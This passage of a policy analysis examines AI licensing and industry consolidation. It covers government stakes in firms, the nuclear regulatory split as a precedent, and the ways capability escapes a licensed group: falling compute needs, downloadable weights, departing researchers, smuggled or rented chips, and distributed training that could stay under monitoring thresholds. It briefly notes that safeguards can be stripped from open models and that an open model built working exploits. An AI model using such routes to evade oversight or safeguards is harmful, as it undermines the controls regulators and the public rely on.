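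Thierer wants to reduce state power, while Chen wants to redirect it. Chen thinks that when the government buys shares, it should consider demanding board seats, vetoes, worker representation and limits on share buybacks. These conditions would give officials the influence over companies that Thierer fears. Chen recognises part of this problem and asks what form of governance could protect public firms from partisan influence when the presidency changes hands, but does not answer the question. In January 2026, he wrote that the administration had shown little interest in steering firms through its stakes. Its pressure on US Steel four months earlier to keep the Illinois plant running is evidence against that.

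Keeping the government out would not spread power widely either. AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* describes OpenAI's power as unaccountable and tied to Microsoft's monopoly, and argues that a few dominant firms have shaped the field of AI research around a scale only they can afford. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors*, companies could gain political power unintentionally as governments came to depend on their systems for critical operations. The Pentagon raised a version of this concern when it objected to Anthropic's limits on military use.

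These are good reasons to regulate private developers, but they don't show that a smaller field would be easier to control. A company has no police or army, and its customers can leave if they have an alternative. The state has both, but it must face elections and courts. An alliance between the state and one or two firms could escape the checks that customers, voters and courts provide. Thierer and Chen mostly agree on this, although they would set different limits on such an alliance. The firms may welcome it. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End* suggests that government demands for shares could help large AI companies, which face a crisis of public legitimacy.

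### Safeguards in a licensing law, and how they fail

Published criteria let a developer know in advance what it must do, and let outsiders compare its treatment with a rival's. They fail when the wording is loose, as with the broadcasters, or when officials settle it late, as in Korea's model contest. With AI, publishing an exact test of hacking ability would also help developers train for it. A regulator could keep the questions secret but publish the pass mark, the procedure and each developer's result.

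Fixed time limits reduce the leverage officials gain from delay. In the earlier example, a four-day limit on delays would cut the average cost of refusing an official's request from $600 million to $240 million. Officials can get round a limit by asking for more information or by inviting the company to start again. The American committee that reviews foreign takeovers has deadlines, but companies often withdraw and refile to avoid a refusal, as Nippon Steel did in 2024 during its bid for US Steel. Deadlines can also make decisions worse. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs US regulators approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs, though the regulators disputed the data. If applications were approved automatically when a deadline passed, a dangerous model could be released, while automatic refusal would let officials block a developer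 by doing nothing.

A duty to give written reasons makes it harder for officials to punish a firm for its politics, because they have to find a lawful explanation that fits the facts, though they can still invent one. In 2019 the Supreme Court found that the Commerce Department had given a contrived reason for adding a citizenship question to the census, which the judges could see because they had the department's internal records. If a decision about an AI model were classified, a court might see only a short summary of the reasons, and the public might see nothing.

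Court review can hold a licensing office to the reasons it gives for its decisions, but a ruling may come after the model is out of date unless a judge suspends the order in the meantime. Judges also tend to defer to the executive on national security, and a firm that needs approval for its next model may not want to sue the office that grants it. Most importantly, a firm has no reason to challenge a decision that favours it, so rivals and customers would need a right to challenge approvals as well as refusals.

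A licensing law could also require several licensees, so that the state never depends on one. But the number of licences is a poor measure of the licensees' independence. Three developers that rent from the same cloud company, or whose largest shareholder is the same government, could all give way to the same pressure. Having several suppliers also makes it easier for officials to drop one that annoys them. OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon kept the state from depending on Anthropic, but it gave Anthropic no protection against the state.

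Sunset dates, which make a power expire unless someone renews it, work badly when the person who holds the power also decides on renewal. American emergency declarations lapse after a year unless the president extends them, and presidents have extended the one on Iran every year since 1979. Renewal by the legislature is a better test, though members may vote for it out of habit or fear of blame for a disaster. Short licence terms, unlike a sunset on the law, increase officials' power, because a developer that must renew its licence every year needs their goodwill every year.

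These rules would bind officials only when they used the licensing law, and the June 2026 order against Anthropic rested on export powers instead. The libertarian Cato Institute's *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington* therefore asks Congress to clarify the limits of agencies' existing authority. Without that clarification, an official who found the licensing procedure inconvenient could use another statute.

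### Separating promotion from supervision

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which had to both promote and police civilian nuclear power after 1954, is the best-known case of an agency with conflicting jobs. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History*, the AEC's regulators tried to protect the public without imposing requirements that would hold back the industry's growth. During the 1960s a growing number of critics called the AEC's rules on radiation, reactor safety, plant siting and the environment too weak.

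The Atomic Energy Commission had already tried a milder solution in 1961, when it separated its regulatory staff from the rest of the organisation but left the same commissioners in charge of both. By 1974 even supporters of nuclear power agreed with its critics that different agencies should promote and regulate it. The House of Representatives passed the final bill by 372 votes to one, and President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and a separate energy research agency both opened on 19 January 1975, and the research agency became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977; both the NRC and the department survived attempts to dismantle them in the early 1980s (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025).

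The regulator was slow to change its behaviour after the split. In March 1979 about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. A presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC, which had taken over the earlier agency's regulatory staff. After the accident, the NRC put much more emphasis on operator training and emergency planning. One accident can't show whether reactors would have been more dangerous without the split, and perhaps only a disaster could have brought those reforms. The case supports separation as a useful first step whose effects take years to appear.

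Japan's main nuclear safety agency sat inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, reviewed the agency's work, but its powers were mostly limited to making recommendations. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, a parliamentary inquiry blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, and Japan created an independent regulator in 2012. A reviewing body therefore needs the power to block decisions as well as organisational separation.

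The separation between promoting an industry and regulating it can also weaken over time. The 1974 act never gave the NRC authority over defence nuclear facilities, according to the NRC's *Governing Legislation*. In May 2025, according to Chen, Trump authorised the Department of Energy to permit privately funded reactors on its own land, so one department again both promotes and authorises reactors at those sites. The order presents nuclear power as a way to strengthen American technology, and the department has picked four of its sites for AI data centres. Three weeks after the order, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the NRC's commissioners.

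The Commerce Department already combines roles in AI that Congress separated for nuclear power. It promotes American AI packages abroad, holds the government's shares in Intel, houses the centre that tests models, and decides which chips and models need an export licence. The FRONTIER Act would also let it license auditors and stop a dangerous model. An official there could then have to decide whether to halt a product that colleagues were promoting to a foreign government. Moving testing and stop orders to a separate agency would remove the most obvious conflict, provided the president could not dismiss its head over an unwelcome decision.

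## What escapes a consolidated industry

A licensing office that avoids these conflicts of interest still controls only the firms it knows about. Outsiders can train a comparable model with less compute, download a released one, hire people who know how to build one, or get chips without officials knowing. No country yet confines frontier development to a licensed group, so the evidence comes from open-weight releases, disputes inside AI companies and the American export controls.

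### Falling compute needs

Developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of capability, because they improve their training methods and data. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need 10²⁶ ÷ r² in two years. The last column of the table assumes that the chips run at 40 per cent of peak speed.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Operations needed after two years | H100s needed to finish in a month |
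|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 11,000 |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 2,800 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 1,000 |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10²² | 28 |

A licence threshold fixed at 10²⁶ operations, the usual figure in American bills, would cover none of these runs. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, a regulator would have to lower the threshold to 10²⁴ within two years to keep covering that capability. Many small companies could then cross it. Even Motif, the small Korean start-up, had 768 chips from the state. The regulator would have to license such companies, which would enlarge the licensed group, or find and stop them all.

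It is very uncertain how fast the compute needed to reach a given AI capability falls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that put the rate at between two- and sixfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between two and 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), bases its figure only on the models that reached each capability level with the least compute. MIRI wants governments to be able to halt AI development, and a high figure supports its case for acting soon. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found rates from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about ten, and describes its method as quite unreliable. All of these estimates depend on a small number of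 models whose training compute outsiders can work out.

Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. It scored 148 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. GPT-5, released almost six months earlier, scored 150 and took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, although Epoch AI labels that estimate speculative. By these estimates, neither model reached the American threshold, and Kimi K2.5 was also below the EU's.

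Small developers may not get the full benefit of algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 came from the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and from a better balance between a model's size and its training data. Both help more as training runs get bigger. In the experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme model of this effect, in which better algorithms eventually stop helping a developer whose compute has stopped growing. That would help a regulator, but the 2025 paper's experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, and it extrapolated the results to runs 100,000 times larger.

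A small developer can also learn from a large one through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In an early example that Epoch AI describes, the language model DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the training compute. Part of the fall in compute needs therefore depends on customers having access to frontier models. A licensed group could slow that fall by restricting access, but it would lose much of its revenue.

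*The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a MIRI paper, argues that to restrain AI for more than a few months, governments would also have to restrict research. If a single consumer graphics card could one day train a dangerous model, controls on compute would stop working altogether. Restricting research would be much more intrusive than licensing a handful of firms, because officials would have to judge which papers and experiments make general-purpose models more efficient.

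### Weights that anyone can download

An outsider who downloads a model needs no training compute. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Capabilities Index. Four months is probably a low estimate, because the top score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace an 8-point gain takes nearly seven months.

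The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag in hacking skills separately in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, then tested it in simulated company networks. One network requires a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's four-month-old Opus 4.6 on the short tasks. On the long attack it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months old. Through most of 2025 AISI had found a lag of six to ten months.

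The gap between open and closed models may have stopped closing since. AISI warned that its result didn't predict whether open models would soon match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had made unusually large jumps in April. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking skills at six to seven months for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that a joint British and American test found Moonshot's Kimi K3 to be the best open-weight model at offensive hacking but far behind the leading American models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), a newsletter essay, adds that closed models tend to hold up better in use than open models with similar scores.

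A model half a year behind the leading ones can still do damage. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks from Firefox security fixes that were public but not yet shipped to users, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

A licence can forbid a developer to publish weights. It could also bar cloud companies from hosting an unlicensed model and businesses from selling products built on it, which would stop most open commercial use in that country. But it can't recall copies that have already been downloaded. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, according to Barnett, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and a cluster of a few GPUs can run a frontier model. AISI notes that users can remove the safeguards, and that the developer can no longer monitor use or withdraw the model. The open models AISI tested were Chinese, so an American licence would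 not have applied to their developers.

A ban on open release would work best before anyone outside the consolidated industry had a comparable model. It would also hurt companies that use open models to keep their data private, and safety researchers, including some at AISI, who need access to weights. Because many small firms build on open models, the ban would concentrate the market for AI products.

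### People who can leave

Researchers who left after a forced merger would take with them knowledge they can't fully write down, such as why one training run failed and which experiment to try next. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, who spent several years on the technical side of a frontier lab, argues that a few researchers often make the difference between leading and following, and that many are rich enough to leave over a principle. California doesn't enforce non-compete agreements, so they can join a rival at once.

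jhallard imagines the government forcing Anthropic to retrain a model without its refusals. Work slows down before anybody resigns, then three or four important people leave within a month, and their teams have to reorganise. The scenario is invented, and it comes from someone whose former colleagues would gain from the belief that they are irreplaceable. The real dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon doesn't test it, because the company refused and never had to retrain anything.

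The best real-world evidence on whether researchers would leave after a forced merger comes from disputes inside companies. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. The board brought him back within days. The employees' motives were mixed, since the dismissal had also endangered a planned sale of their shares. An earlier disagreement at OpenAI, partly about safety, led a group of senior staff to leave and found Anthropic, which added a frontier developer to the industry. Nobody knows how many researchers would leave after a merger forced by the state.

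Under a strict licensing law, staff who left a merged American project couldn't start a competitor without a licence, so some would probably stay, and others would move abroad or stop working on AI. jhallard suggests that the government could also use visas to steer foreign researchers towards favoured labs. But foreign researchers can just as easily be steered out of the country.

Meta hired researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind with enormous pay offers, and jhallard wrote in early 2026 that it had still not caught up. But that April its Muse Spark model scored 155 on Epoch AI's index, against nearly 158 for OpenAI's best model at the time, so money and compute seem to have closed most of the gap. Barnett thinks the small number of top researchers helps regulators, because a secret project would struggle to recruit them unnoticed.

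This protection may weaken as AI takes over more of the research. jhallard argues that a lab dependent on 200 irreplaceable people breaks under government pressure, while one run by 15 executives and a largely automated research operation would be much easier to manage. Automation would make a merger easier for the same reason. It would also help outsiders, who could use a capable model, perhaps a downloaded one, in place of experts they lack.

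### Smuggled chips, rented chips and scattered training

The export controls show how much hardware can be smuggled past a government that is trying to stop it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combined two methods to reach its median of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. One added up the chips in indictments and press investigations and assumed that authorities and journalists catch about a quarter of cases, which gave a median of about 530,000. The other multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by their likely sales, which gave a median of about 700,000. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 was about three times its estimate for 2024.

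Most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, which nobody knows. Trade records offer a partial check. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

The median is slightly more than all the compute SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025, but it is spread across many buyers. One dealer described orders of 200 or 300 chips at a time, too few for a frontier training run. Larger shipments happen too. Prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment, equivalent to perhaps 141,000 H100s, though it is unclear how much of it reached China.

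Renting compute is easier than smuggling chips and harder to measure. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available for rent worldwide. That is an upper limit on what Chinese companies could have rented, and the true figure is certainly far lower. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know the true figure unless cloud companies identify their customers. The November 2026 export rule goes some way towards that.

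Training across many sites could hide a large run from a regulator that watches only large clusters. Each site trains its own copy of the model, periodically exchanges compressed updates with the others over the internet, and continues from the combined result. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters this way on up to 112 H100s across three continents. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, so the run's trillion tokens required roughly 6 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of the American threshold. Later public runs have been larger, but there is no reliable estimate of how large a hidden one could be.

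This method becomes more useful as training needs less compute. If each site stays just under 758 H100s, the limit in the November rule, and loses no speed by working over the internet, a month-long run of 10²⁶ operations would need 132 sites. A run of 10²⁵ would need 14, and one of 10²⁴ would need two. The rule counts linked data centres together, so the developer would have to hide the links between sites as well as the chips. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic such training produces, though a skilled group might disguise that traffic.

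### When a small group would keep its lead

A few firms may keep the strongest models even if older models spread everywhere. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, so the leading models keep improving while outsiders catch up to earlier ones. Methods that lower compute needs also help the leading firms, which can apply them on bigger machines.

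How long the lead lasts depends on three quantities. Suppose the licensed group has k times the compute of the strongest outsider, the outsider's compute grows g-fold a year, and the compute needed for a given capability falls r-fold a year. The outsider matches the group's present model after t years, when (g × r)ᵗ = k, so

t = log k ÷ log(g × r).

The table gives t in months. The ratio of 16 is the top American labs' estimated advantage over the Chinese ones. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The first and third rows give t if the outsider keeps pace with that growth.

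| Group's advantage and outsider's growth | r = 3 | r = 6 | r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times, outsider grows 2.5-fold a year | 17 | 12 | 10 |
| 16 times, outsider's compute frozen | 30 | 19 | 14 |
| 100 times, outsider grows 2.5-fold a year | 27 | 20 | 17 |

Freezing the outsider's compute adds four to 13 months, a reasonable estimate of what perfect chip controls could achieve. The benefit is smallest when compute needs fall fastest.

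The observed lags are much shorter than the table suggests. Closing a 16-fold gap in four months would take a combined improvement of about 4,100-fold (16³) a year, which no serious estimate supports. Chinese developers have probably made up part of the difference by distilling American models and reading published research. Benchmark scores may also overstate their models' abilities. A compute advantage alone therefore wouldn't protect a licensed group that kept selling access to its best models.

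For the lead to last, the group's compute would have to grow at least as fast as everyone else's. If it grew fivefold a year and the outsider's 2.5-fold, the ratio between them would double annually and, with r at 6, the lead would lengthen by about three months each year. But training runs can't outgrow the supply of chips indefinitely unless the group takes a rising share of the world's compute. The group would also have to keep its methods and weights from leaking, since one theft or open release would give outsiders a finished model whatever the ratio. And it would have to include every developer near the frontier, unless other governments restrained its rivals in a similar way.

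Even a lasting lead gives limited protection against dangers that begin at a fixed level of capability. If a licensed model became good enough to help an amateur shut down a hospital's computers, an outsider would have a model that could do the same about 12 months later in the table's middle case, however far ahead the group was by then. In the meantime, defenders could use the group's stronger models to find and repair the weaknesses, if the licence gave them access.
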